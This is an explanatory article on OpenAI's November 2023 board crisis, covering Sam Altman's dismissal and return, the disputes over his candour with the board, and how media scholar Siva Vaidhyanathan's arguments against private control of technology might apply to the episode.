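# Siva Vaidhyanathan on Sam Altman, OpenAI and the November 2023 board crisis

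## Vaidhyanathan, OpenAI and the five days in November 2023

Siva Vaidhyanathan is an American media scholar who has published books since 2001 on technology, information and the companies that control both. He is Robertson Professor of Media Studies at the University of Virginia, where he also directs the Center for Media and Citizenship. He spent five years as a journalist and earned a doctorate in American studies before writing books, and his University of Virginia staff page, *Siva Vaidhyanathan*, lists five of his own. The two most relevant to his case against private control of technology are *The Googlization of Everything* (2011) and *Antisocial Media* (2018), which is about Facebook. Both came out before OpenAI had a commercial arm, so applying their arguments to the company takes some inference. He has a regular column in the Guardian and, according to his Karsh Institute of Democracy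 profile, *Siva Vaidhyanathan*, also writes often for Wired. He is now working on a three-volume study of the consequences of artificial intelligence.

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, and Sam Altman is its chief executive. On Friday 17 November 2023, the directors of the charity that controlled the company dismissed him. Five days later he had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving. The episode is a useful test for anyone who doubts that technology companies can govern themselves, because OpenAI's founders shared some of that doubt and designed the company around it. Its directors owed their duty to a public mission, its investors had no vote on who ran the company, and the directors used their power once, when they dismissed Altman.

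### The charity and its subsidiary

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* recounts that the founders announced $1 billion in commitments from funders and said they would spend only a tiny part of it in the next few years.

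That estimate did not last. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from a lawsuit that co-founder Elon Musk later brought against OpenAI. It found that by June 2017, OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips just to train a program for the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives worked out the price and turned the project down.

In March 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit set up a capped-profit subsidiary to raise money. Investors and employees could hold stakes in it and earn a return up to a ceiling. OpenAI (2019) set the ceiling for the first investors at 100 times their investment, so a $1 million stake could return at most $100 million. Anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit board controlled the subsidiary, and all its investors and employees signed an agreement that OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense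 of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold stakes at any one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including payouts. A later operating agreement, which the campaign Not For Private Gain has quoted, likewise placed the duty to the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit".

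Microsoft became by far the largest investor. It invested $1 billion in 2019, agreed to as much as $2 billion more in 2021 and added $10 billion in January 2023, for a total of about $13 billion. In 2019 it also obtained exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. It did not get a seat on the nonprofit board. The cap did not trouble Microsoft much. Amy Hood, its finance chief, wrote to colleagues in 2019 that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Microsoft projected a return of $92 billion in a January 2023 memo, which GeekWire reported from the trial of Musk's suit.

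Microsoft did have one formal power, an effective veto over certain "Major Decisions". According to an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, these needed the approval of a majority of the investors, weighted by contribution, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. GeekWire's list of these decisions covers changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution, but not the choice of chief executive.

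### Four votes out of six

Bylaws from January 2016 let a majority of the directors add or remove board members without outside approval. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* described the board as "answerable only to itself". It had eight members in March 2019. Several senior directors then left, often citing conflicts of interest, and by November 2023 the board had six members overseeing a company reportedly worth $80 billion. Marissa Mayer, the former chief executive of Yahoo, said at the time that most companies of that size have between 8 and 15 directors.

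| Director | Position in November 2023 | On 17 November | On the new board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Lost his post and his seat | No, but returned as chief executive |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chairman of the board | Lost his seat, then resigned | No, but returned to the company |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Voted to dismiss | No |
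| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Voted to dismiss | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted to dismiss | No |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | Voted to dismiss | No |

Firing Altman required four votes on the six-member board. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, who did not work for OpenAI, had three, so they needed the support of one of the three insiders. Sutskever gave them the fourth vote. Toner later confirmed the count when she referred to "all four of us who fired him" (Fortune, 2024). The 2019 board had eight members, so the same four people would have needed one more vote for a majority.

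After the vote removed Altman and Brockman, the board had four members, and the three outside directors were a majority who could block Altman's return on their own. Sutskever changed his mind within three days, but that alone could not bring Altman back. Anyone who wanted Altman reinstated had to persuade the outside directors or get them to resign.

### From the dismissal to the return

On Thursday evening, the four directors told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon Pacific time on Friday. Murati had called Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, 10 to 15 minutes earlier, and Microsoft got no other notice. OpenAI (2023) announced that a board review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board in carrying out its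 responsibilities. The announcement gave no examples, and what the phrase referred to has been disputed ever since.

Brockman was to step down as chairman but keep his job, reporting to the new chief executive. He did not know about the meeting to dismiss Altman in advance, according to a post that Fortune (2023) cited. He resigned within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers left the same night.

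By Saturday evening, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had the papers ready for a new subsidiary that OpenAI's team could join, Microsoft RAI Inc., which the company could register as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that hiring the team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they had yet to receive. Nadella has since acknowledged a figure of up to $29 billion, in testimony covered in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026).

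On Sunday Altman went back to OpenAI's headquarters, but the board refused to reinstate him. Instead it made Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, OpenAI's second interim chief executive in three days. Shear replaced Murati, who had been pushing for Altman's return. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and members of their team.

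The staff answered on Monday with an open letter to the board. "Your actions have made it obvious that you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI," they wrote, in the text MoneyCentral reprinted. They threatened to leave for the new Microsoft subsidiary unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman came back. They added that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for all. They also accused the directors of telling OpenAI's managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

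An early copy of the letter carried more than 500 names, according to FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. By the end of the day, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had helped cause the crisis and now publicly regretted it. He testified in 2026 that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026).

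The 97% figure leaves little doubt that the staff would not accept the decision, but it is weaker evidence of what they thought of Altman or the mission. With Microsoft's assurance, signing carried little risk, while the collapse of OpenAI threatened shares that many of them were counting on. A venture capital firm may also have helped draft the petition, according to a journalist's understanding reported in Fortune (2023). The staff never had to carry out their threat, so it is unknown how many of the 747 would have left.

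The three outside directors held out through Monday night, while investors looked into legal action. There had also been brief talks about a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Sutskever described the talks in the testimony that Drew covered in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Shear, the board's appointee, threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

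By Tuesday the bargaining was about who would replace the directors. Altman texted names to Microsoft's executives, who replied with their opinions. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave one candidate a "strong strong no". A version of the thread that GeekWire later obtained identified the candidate as Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella opposed her too. He testified that she had ties to a competitor, that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored those views.

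OpenAI announced Altman's return late on Tuesday 21 November in California, when it was already Wednesday in Europe. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, formerly co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member of the old board to stay. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024. In his message to staff on his return, which OpenAI published, Altman wrote that "we didn't lose a single employee".

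### Legal power and practical power

Nobody overruled the nonprofit board during the five days. Investors had no vote against it, and it kept its legal right to choose the chief executive throughout. But that right was of little use without researchers, money and computing power, none of which the board controlled. The researchers could resign, and investors supplied the money and the computers. Jeremy Kahn, whose analysis Fortune (2023) quoted, called OpenAI "entirely dependent on Microsoft's cloud computing data centers" and argued that it had in effect handed Microsoft control that no governance document recorded. Microsoft could have cut off that computing power. Nothing in GeekWire's account suggests that it threatened to, and it had little need to, since it had offered jobs to OpenAI's whole staff.

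Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, quoted in Fortune (2023) during the crisis, granted that the directors could legally go on running OpenAI forever. But if everyone left to join Altman at Microsoft, he asked, "what is the point of continuing to control OpenAI?"

The directors could have given the answer that so angered the staff, that a charity with a duty to humanity may have to let its company fail. OpenAI's own rules tended to support this. In 2019 it had told investors that it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation even if they received nothing. But Microsoft's offer greatly weakened the argument, because the same people would probably have continued the same work on the same computers, inside an ordinary corporation with no charter and no nonprofit board above it. Closing OpenAI would have ended the directors' influence over the technology without slowing it much.

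Nadella denied in court that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. He also said that he had not wanted to hire the team, and that the worst outcome would have been them going to a competitor. His account is plausible, and the documents that suggest he pushed harder come from exhibits that Musk's side selected. The offer to hire the team still worked as leverage, because once the staff had somewhere to go, the directors could keep their seats only by risking the company.

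They still gained something. Altman returned without a seat on the board, and the new directors commissioned an independent review of the events. The legal structure also survived the crisis, with the capped-profit subsidiary remaining in place until October 2025, when a public benefit corporation took over its role, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

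## Vaidhyanathan's case against private control of technology

Vaidhyanathan is not known to have discussed Altman, OpenAI or the board crisis in any column, interview or lecture. His view of them must therefore be inferred from his writing on AI in general, on Google and Facebook, and on Elon Musk, whom he criticised at length less than three weeks after Altman's return. His position on who should control important technology is fairly clear from that work, but it is harder to apply to OpenAI because he developed it by studying companies that had powerful founders and were not controlled by a charity.

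### What he has written about AI companies

Vaidhyanathan's most direct comments on the AI industry come in *My students are using AI to cheat*, a Guardian column published on 18 May 2023, six months before the crisis. He names ChatGPT but not OpenAI or Altman. His teaching assistants had caught four students in a lecture course of 120 using such programs to write short essays. He wrote that the essays were easy to spot because they contained "spectacular errors", did not answer the question or did not sound human.

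Many of the people who developed AI models, and who "have enriched themselves", were warning that AI might become sentient and take control of important areas of life. Vaidhyanathan replied that such predictions assume the technology will work as designed, and most things don't. Predictive software had for years distorted policing and sentencing in the United States, harming Black people in particular. Insurers and health care providers were using machine learning with little transparency or regulation. He argued that people avoided the subject of AI because it seemed too complicated, which left its present harms unexamined, and that they worried instead about futures out of *The Matrix*. Both mistakes, in his view, allowed companies that deploy AI irresponsibly to exploit the public.

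Vaidhyanathan was writing about developers as a group and named none of them. His description partly fits Altman, who often warned about the dangers of AI while running the company that had done most to popularise it. But two days before the column appeared, Altman told a US Senate hearing that he had no equity in OpenAI, so the remark about enrichment does not straightforwardly apply to him.

Part of the column is also out of date. Vaidhyanathan wrote that the systems did not work well at all "as of 2023", and that when they got something right it was by coincidence. He quoted a colleague, the data scientist Rafael Alvarado, who called them "good at form; bad at content". By late 2026, AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. This progress weakens his reason for dismissing the larger dangers,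 which relied on the technology falling short, but not his call for more oversight, since capable systems need oversight at least as much as bad ones.

OpenAI's founders put a nonprofit board in charge partly because they took those larger dangers seriously, so the May 2023 column alone does not show that Vaidhyanathan would have sided with the directors against Altman. He might well have thought that both sides were arguing about the wrong risks.

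He has since spoken about AI at greater length. UC Santa Cruz's *The High Cost of Outsourcing Thought* summarises his 2025 convocation talk, subtitled "On the Ideology of Artificial Intelligence". In it, he examined the ideas behind the rush to deploy generative AI, which produces text and images, and predictive AI, which makes forecasts about people and events. He asked what problem society hopes to solve with these tools, and what it gains and loses by using them. The University of Houston (2026) announced a lecture by him on 5 February 2026 about what social media and AI are doing to democracy.

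### Techno-fundamentalism, public failure and the sincere founder

Vaidhyanathan has long asked what problem a technology is supposed to solve. In *The Googlization of Everything* (2011) he wrote of "techno-fundamentalism", the faith that new technology will solve problems, including those that technology caused. Someone with this faith responds to a harmful product by asking for a better one, and seldom asks whether anyone should build such products.

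OpenAI's founding partly fits this pattern, though this is an inference and Vaidhyanathan has not made the comparison. The founders thought that advanced AI could be dangerous, and they responded by setting out to build it themselves. They reasoned that if other companies were going to build AGI anyway, it might be better for a cautious organisation to build it first. Calling this techno-fundamentalism describes an attitude, but it doesn't show that the founders were wrong about their competitors.

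Another idea from the same book, "public failure", is more useful here. Vaidhyanathan uses the term for what happens when weakened public institutions leave a task to private firms, and in 2011 he applied it to Google. On this view, the government that left room for the company shares the blame, and the company's good behaviour is a secondary question because even a well-run firm is doing a job that the public should have kept.

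Applied to OpenAI, this argument would place the mistake earlier than most accounts do. Critics of the company's turn to commerce usually start in 2019, with the capped-profit subsidiary and Microsoft's first billion dollars. On the public failure reading, the trouble began in 2015, when a few private individuals appointed themselves to look after a technology they expected to affect everyone. The nonprofit board was a private body with a public mission, and its directors chose their own colleagues and answered to no voters. On this view, Microsoft's later arrival was a second stage of the same problem, since no public body had offered OpenAI the computing power it needed.

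In *Antisocial Media* (2018), Vaidhyanathan says he thinks Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg sincerely believes in his mission, and he treats that sincerity as a source of harm. A founder who is sure that his product does good has little reason to accept outside limits. This argument turns a common defence of technology executives, that they mean well, into a criticism.

The argument that sincerity makes power dangerous applies to Altman only if he believed in OpenAI's mission. His candour is only indirect evidence of that, because he could have believed in the mission and still misled the board about it. The argument also applies to the directors who dismissed him. According to the staff's letter, they said that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission, which is something only sincere people would say. If the argument is right, the directors needed outside limits as much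 as Altman did.

### The case against Musk

Vaidhyanathan (2023) gave the fullest recent statement of his views on private control in *Elon Musk’s Real Threat to Democracy Isn’t What You Think*, published in The Nation on 11 December 2023. He argued that Musk was dangerous because he owned communications infrastructure that other people could not do without. The feature does not mention Altman or OpenAI.

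Vaidhyanathan begins by arguing that Musk's real power comes from Starlink, the satellite internet service run by his rocket company, SpaceX, rather than from Twitter. Through Starlink, Musk can cut off or restore internet access for millions of people whenever he likes. Twitter had hardly ever ranked among the ten most-used social media services and had never made a significant profit when Musk paid $44 billion for it in 2022. A year later it had lost 16% of its users.

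Vaidhyanathan's main evidence is Musk's control of Starlink during the war in Ukraine. Civilians and soldiers there had relied on the service since February 2022, and NATO governments and private donors had supplied most of the receivers. Musk refused to extend it into Russian-occupied territory, saying he wanted to avoid taking part in a major act of war. Vaidhyanathan read this refusal as accepting Russia's claims to Crimea and the Donbas in practice. Earlier magnates had hyped wars, like the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst, or propped up the powers fighting them, like the banker J.P. Morgan, but he wrote that none of them could directly shape the outcome of a major war on a whim.

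"Whim" is a little unfair, since Musk gave a reason and a cautious government might have made the same choice. But the argument would hold even if he had decided well, because nobody was in a position to remove him from SpaceX the way voters can remove a government.

Vaidhyanathan then explains that customers cannot simply leave Starlink, because large parts of the world have no underground cables to use instead. By late 2023, Starlink had launched more than 5,000 satellites and served more than 60 countries, and Musk planned to have 42,000 satellites. Vaidhyanathan repeats the public failure argument, without using the term, when he blames American policy of the 1990s. At the time, the United States used trade negotiations to ensure that private operators built most of the world's digital infrastructure. He calls this "a colossal mistake" that turned privacy, security and diversity of viewpoint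 into afterthoughts.

Much of the feature concerns ownership. SpaceX was a private company, while Zuckerberg's Meta and the cable company Comcast were publicly traded and had to answer to shareholders and regulators. Pension funds and university endowments can press managers about environmental damage or harm to democracy. Short sellers, who bet that a share price will fall, have a reason to expose bad accounting. Musk nearly lost his leadership role at Tesla, his publicly traded car company, after falsely announcing that he might take it private.

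This contrast is weaker than Vaidhyanathan makes it. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes through a special class of shares, so the other shareholders can complain but cannot dismiss him. Rupert Murdoch, Vaidhyanathan's own example, also ran publicly traded companies, yet when regulators fined him or he lost in court, he "just took the write-offs and forged ahead".

Vaidhyanathan then divides the media into layers. Infrastructure such as cables, routers and satellites is at the bottom. Above it are applications such as Google and Facebook, which decide what people see, and above those is content. Regulators pay most attention to content, the only layer where some competition survives. Vaidhyanathan argues that control matters most at the bottom, because people can usually choose their applications but rarely have a meaningful choice of network. He cites a McKinsey estimate that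 private equity controlled $675 billion of the global technology market in 2022, up from $100 billion in 2012.

Finally, Vaidhyanathan turns to venture capital, whose investors, he writes, often act on gut instinct and hand large sums to unproven entrepreneurs. He cites the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos and the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX as results. Musk learned business in this world, and private ownership has since spared him much of the discipline that markets impose on others. In passing, Vaidhyanathan includes Musk's AI company, xAI, among the "moonshot vanity projects" that might never be viable. That judgement looks weaker now that xAI is the AI division of SpaceX, because the company he considered most dangerous also develops AI models.

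### Where OpenAI fits the argument

OpenAI in 2023 looked less accountable than Meta by the standard Vaidhyanathan applied to Musk. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so short sellers could not bet against it and pension funds could not raise questions at an annual meeting. Altman also came from venture capital. Before he led OpenAI full-time, he was president of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups at a very early stage.

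The comparison fails on the point that mattered most in November 2023. OpenAI had a board that could dismiss its chief executive, and did. The board's purpose, according to Santa Clara University's *OpenAI’s Board Might Have Been Dysfunctional–But They Made the Right Choice* (2023), was "to remove profit interests from the equation". Google, Facebook and SpaceX had no such board. In his feature, Vaidhyanathan compares private companies with publicly traded ones but does not consider a company controlled by a charity, so he does not directly address whether such a board could work.

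The events of that week also complicate his view of shareholders. Microsoft is publicly traded, which he considers a more accountable kind of company, and its shareholders had strong reason to want Altman working for it. Santa Clara University noted that financial markets responded well when Nadella offered him a job. By protecting his own shareholders, Nadella helped defeat a board that owed its duty to the public. Vaidhyanathan concedes that shareholders are far from a uniformly good influence, given the pressure on managers to maximise returns. The problem goes further, because although shareholders can restrain a chief executive who is damaging a company's value, they have little reason to support a mission that might reduce it.

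Vaidhyanathan criticises Musk for recoiling at the idea that workers might have a legitimate say in how he runs his businesses. OpenAI's staff had more say than almost any workforce in the industry, and they used it to bring back Altman. Many of them also held stakes in the company. Someone who generally favoured giving workers power over executives could not have decided which side to take on that basis alone.

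Vaidhyanathan's distinction between applications and infrastructure is more helpful. ChatGPT is an application, and a user who dislikes it can switch to a competitor, but it ran on infrastructure that belonged to Microsoft. Applied to OpenAI, his argument about Starlink would shift attention from Altman's personality to who owns the data centres. This too is an inference, and a limited one, because Microsoft's job offers weakened the directors more than its computers did.

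A critic was blunter about the crisis in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, describing OpenAI as a nonprofit that had "proven entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism". "Entirely" is too strong, because the board dismissed a successful chief executive against the interests of OpenAI's largest investor. Vaidhyanathan's work supports a more limited claim, that a private charity is a poor substitute for a public institution.

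### What he proposes instead

Vaidhyanathan prefers public infrastructure to private infrastructure. He thinks the world has missed its chance to create internet service as a public utility, and suggests starting now with "a serious effort to work through the costs and benefits" of nationalising satellite systems such as Starlink. He admits that a hasty or nationalistic approach could extend the American dominance that produced Musk, but concludes that "we no longer have a choice".

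That conclusion goes further than the proposal. If the costs and benefits still need working through, it is too early to call nationalisation unavoidable. Nationalisation would also only partly solve the Ukrainian problem, because control of the service would pass from Musk to the US government, which Ukrainians cannot vote for either. No published reply to the feature has come to light, so Vaidhyanathan has not answered these objections.

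His specific proposals for AI are much smaller and mostly concern teaching. In The Guardian he said he would require students to write in class and to question each other's group presentations. He would also have them generate text with an AI model and check its claims and citations, perhaps starting with an essay in his own style. He complained in the same column that machine learning lacks oversight and regulation, but did not say what the rules should be.

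His remedy for Starlink would not transfer easily to an AI company. A government that took over a satellite network would still have the satellites, but if it had taken over OpenAI in 2023, it might have been in the same position as the directors, with legal control of a company whose researchers were about to leave for Microsoft. Public ownership of data centres would be closer to his argument about infrastructure. It would also be more practical, because researchers who left would still need computers, and a public owner could set conditions on their use.

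## Altman's candour and the competing explanations of the crisis

What the crisis shows about private control of technology depends on why it happened. People who took part have blamed Altman's dishonesty, a quarrel over AI safety, and a board that was out of its depth, and more than one of these explanations may be right. Some of the evidence is in documents from 2023, but much of the rest is testimony given years later or press reporting that relies partly on unnamed insiders.

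### What Altman said about his own power

In 2023 Altman regularly told audiences not to rely on his good character. On 16 May he testified to a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI was "governed by a nonprofit", and he asked for a federal agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most powerful AI models. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI, according to the U.S. Senate's transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*.

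Altman was blunter at a Bloomberg conference on 22 June. On whether the world should trust him, he said "You shouldn't", and he pointed out that he had no super-voting shares and that "the board can fire me" (Fast Company Middle East, *Sam Altman*). *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (Robison, 2023) reports that he had initially gone without equity to keep a majority of the board independent of the company, and stood to gain only an "immaterial" amount through Y Combinator. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's founder and Altman's mentor, had suggested another motive, telling the New York Times that "he likes power".

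Altman also wanted to keep OpenAI off the stock market. He said that once the company had developed superintelligence, it would probably make decisions that investors "would view very strangely", as Shin reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now* (2023). OpenAI had no public shareholders and no licensing agency oversaw it, so the nonprofit board was the main check on Altman. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed him, later testified that this arrangement worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed.

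Altman's Senate answer about equity was incomplete. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Steven Molo, Elon Musk's lawyer in his suit against OpenAI, challenged Altman that year for not telling the senators about an indirect interest he held through another company. If this was the Y Combinator interest, Altman was not really hiding it, since he publicly acknowledged it five weeks after the hearing.

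### The directors' complaints

The most important document is a 52-page memo that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote for the three outside directors in 2023. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. In sworn testimony from October 2025, reproduced in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that one or more of the directors, most likely Adam D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots. Sutskever thought the directors should dismiss Altman. By the time most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", he had been considering this for at least a year. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and did not send it to Altman, because he feared Altman would "find a way to make them [the discussions] disappear".

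Sutskever wrote the memo before the dismissal, so he cannot have invented its charges afterwards to justify it. But the memo is a poor record of what happened. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people he named. For example, he wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour because Murati had told him so after a conversation with another colleague, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. When a lawyer for OpenAI asked why he had not spoken to the people in the memo, he said that it "didn't occur to me".

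Murati filled part of this gap in recorded testimony played at the May 2026 trial. She said that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She had still campaigned for his return, as Sutskever eventually did. This was not necessarily inconsistent, since they could distrust Altman and still prefer his return to the company's collapse. Sutskever also had a financial reason to protect OpenAI, as he put his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). That stake makes his criticism of Altman more believable, although he now runs a competing AI company.

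Helen Toner, another outside director, said on the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. Her best-known example, reported by Fortune, was that the directors learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. This is weak evidence of deceit. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

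Toner's complaint about the OpenAI Startup Fund is more serious. She said Altman had not told the board that he legally owned the fund, while presenting himself as an independent director without a financial interest. OpenAI has said that it put the fund in his name temporarily to get started quickly, and that he had no personal investment in it. He gave up ownership in 2024. Even if he never stood to make money from the fund, directors who relied on his independence needed to know that he owned it.

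Toner also said that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board after she published a paper in October 2023. Sutskever recalled that the paper criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. He thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point supported removing her. Altman therefore had a reasonable grievance against her, whether or not he pursued it honestly.

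Ortutay and O'Brien reported that at the trial Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified to "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour and said that others at the company were copying his dishonesty. A pattern like this is hard to prove or disprove, because each incident may have an innocent explanation. But the directors only had to decide whether they could rely on what their chief executive told them, which did not require proving fraud.

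Altman says these were misunderstandings. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to ABC7 News. Bloomberg Government reported in *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) that the case had produced no "smoking-gun" document or message by the trial's third week.

### The unpublished review and the New Yorker investigation

OpenAI's new board had a chance to settle the question in 2024. A committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with the former directors. OODA Loop (2024) noted that OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's report.

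According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board led to his dismissal. It concluded that the board's 17 November statement, which called Altman "not consistently candid", accurately described the directors' reasons. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

None of this settles whether Altman lied. A statement can accurately give the directors' reasons even if the directors were mistaken about the facts. They were also free to dismiss a chief executive they no longer trusted, even if his conduct did not force them to. The summary contains no findings on individual complaints, such as those about the Startup Fund or those in the memo. OpenAI also adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline, both of which would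 have helped the old board.

The committee's independence is also open to question. Altman testified in 2026 that he had agreed to return only if the old board left and was replaced by one that "would work with me". Taylor and Summers joined on those terms and then oversaw the inquiry into him. This does not prove that they were biased, and Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. They later wrote that Altman had been highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. That may well be true, but it is evidence of how he treated them, and the complaint was about how he had treated their predecessors. Publishing the inquiry's report would have been a better answer.

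In April 2026 the New Yorker published some of what had been missing, in "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The article ran to 16,000 words, according to *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). Tech Brew reported that the reporters used Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, took while working on safety at OpenAI. They also interviewed more than 100 people, Farrow said in a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. The reporters described Sutskever's memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Altman responded in a blog post, AI Directory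 reported.

Amodei left OpenAI well before the crisis, so his notes show that distrust of Altman did not begin with the directors who dismissed him. But Amodei was hardly neutral. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have its president, Greg Brockman, fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for not taking a firm position on this. Amodei now leads one of OpenAI's main competitors. The number of interviews is impressive but hard to weigh, because some sources may have been repeating what others had told them, as Sutskever did with Murati's account.

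### Was it about safety?

Many early accounts described the crisis as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and some of them give priority to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Accelerationists want to build and release AI as fast as possible. In these accounts, cautious directors removed a chief executive who was moving too quickly.

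Some evidence supports this explanation. Fortune (2023) noted that, a month before the dismissal, Sutskever had told MIT Technology Review that his new focus was preventing a superintelligence from going rogue. According to an Atlantic article summarised in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, he told three directors that he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". Toner had links to Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism. Sutskever testified that she told executives that the destruction of OpenAI could be consistent with its mission, and he remembered her as the director most supportive of a merger with Anthropic.

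But Sutskever, who was as worried about superintelligence as anyone on the board, was "very unhappy" about the merger idea. He also said that destroying OpenAI at that point would definitely not have served the mission. WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The accelerationist label also fitted Altman poorly in 2023, when he was asking Congress to license his own industry. He sounded more like an accelerationist at a Senate hearing in 2025, where Tech Policy Press reported that he called for regulation "that does not slow us down", but that was too late to explain the dismissal.

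The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released in November 2023, shows why safety and candour are hard to separate. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. In his memo, Sutskever had made a related accusation about the Deployment Safety Board, OpenAI's internal body for reviewing new models. Under oath, he said he did not know whether the model had gone through this review or whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it through. At the time, he had thought he knew, based on what Murati told him.

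David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, said a nonprofit board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion assumed that the allegation was true, which Sutskever's evidence does not establish. The principle is still sound, and it may reconcile WilmerHale's finding with Toner's account. She said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. The directors could not oversee safety with information they did not trust, so they had reason to worry even if they did not think any particular product was dangerous.

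### The case against the board

Even if Altman was dishonest, the directors may have handled his dismissal badly. Sutskever, who voted for it, testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. He did not recall discussing with the other directors whether to interview the people he had named in his memo. WilmerHale found that the board had acted without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever had thought that the staff would not "feel strongly either way".

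The directors had some reason to keep their plans secret before the vote. If Altman had found out, he could have tried to change the board first. Toner said he was already trying to remove her, and with a friendlier director in her place, his opponents would have been one vote short.

The directors' silence afterwards is much harder to defend. Fortune (2023) reported that the staff's open letter accused the board of giving no evidence and negotiating in bad faith. Meanwhile, the directors were hearing that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup", McCauley testified. The directors may have wanted to protect Murati and other sources, but they left almost everyone at OpenAI with only one side of the story. Toner did not give her detailed examples until six months later.

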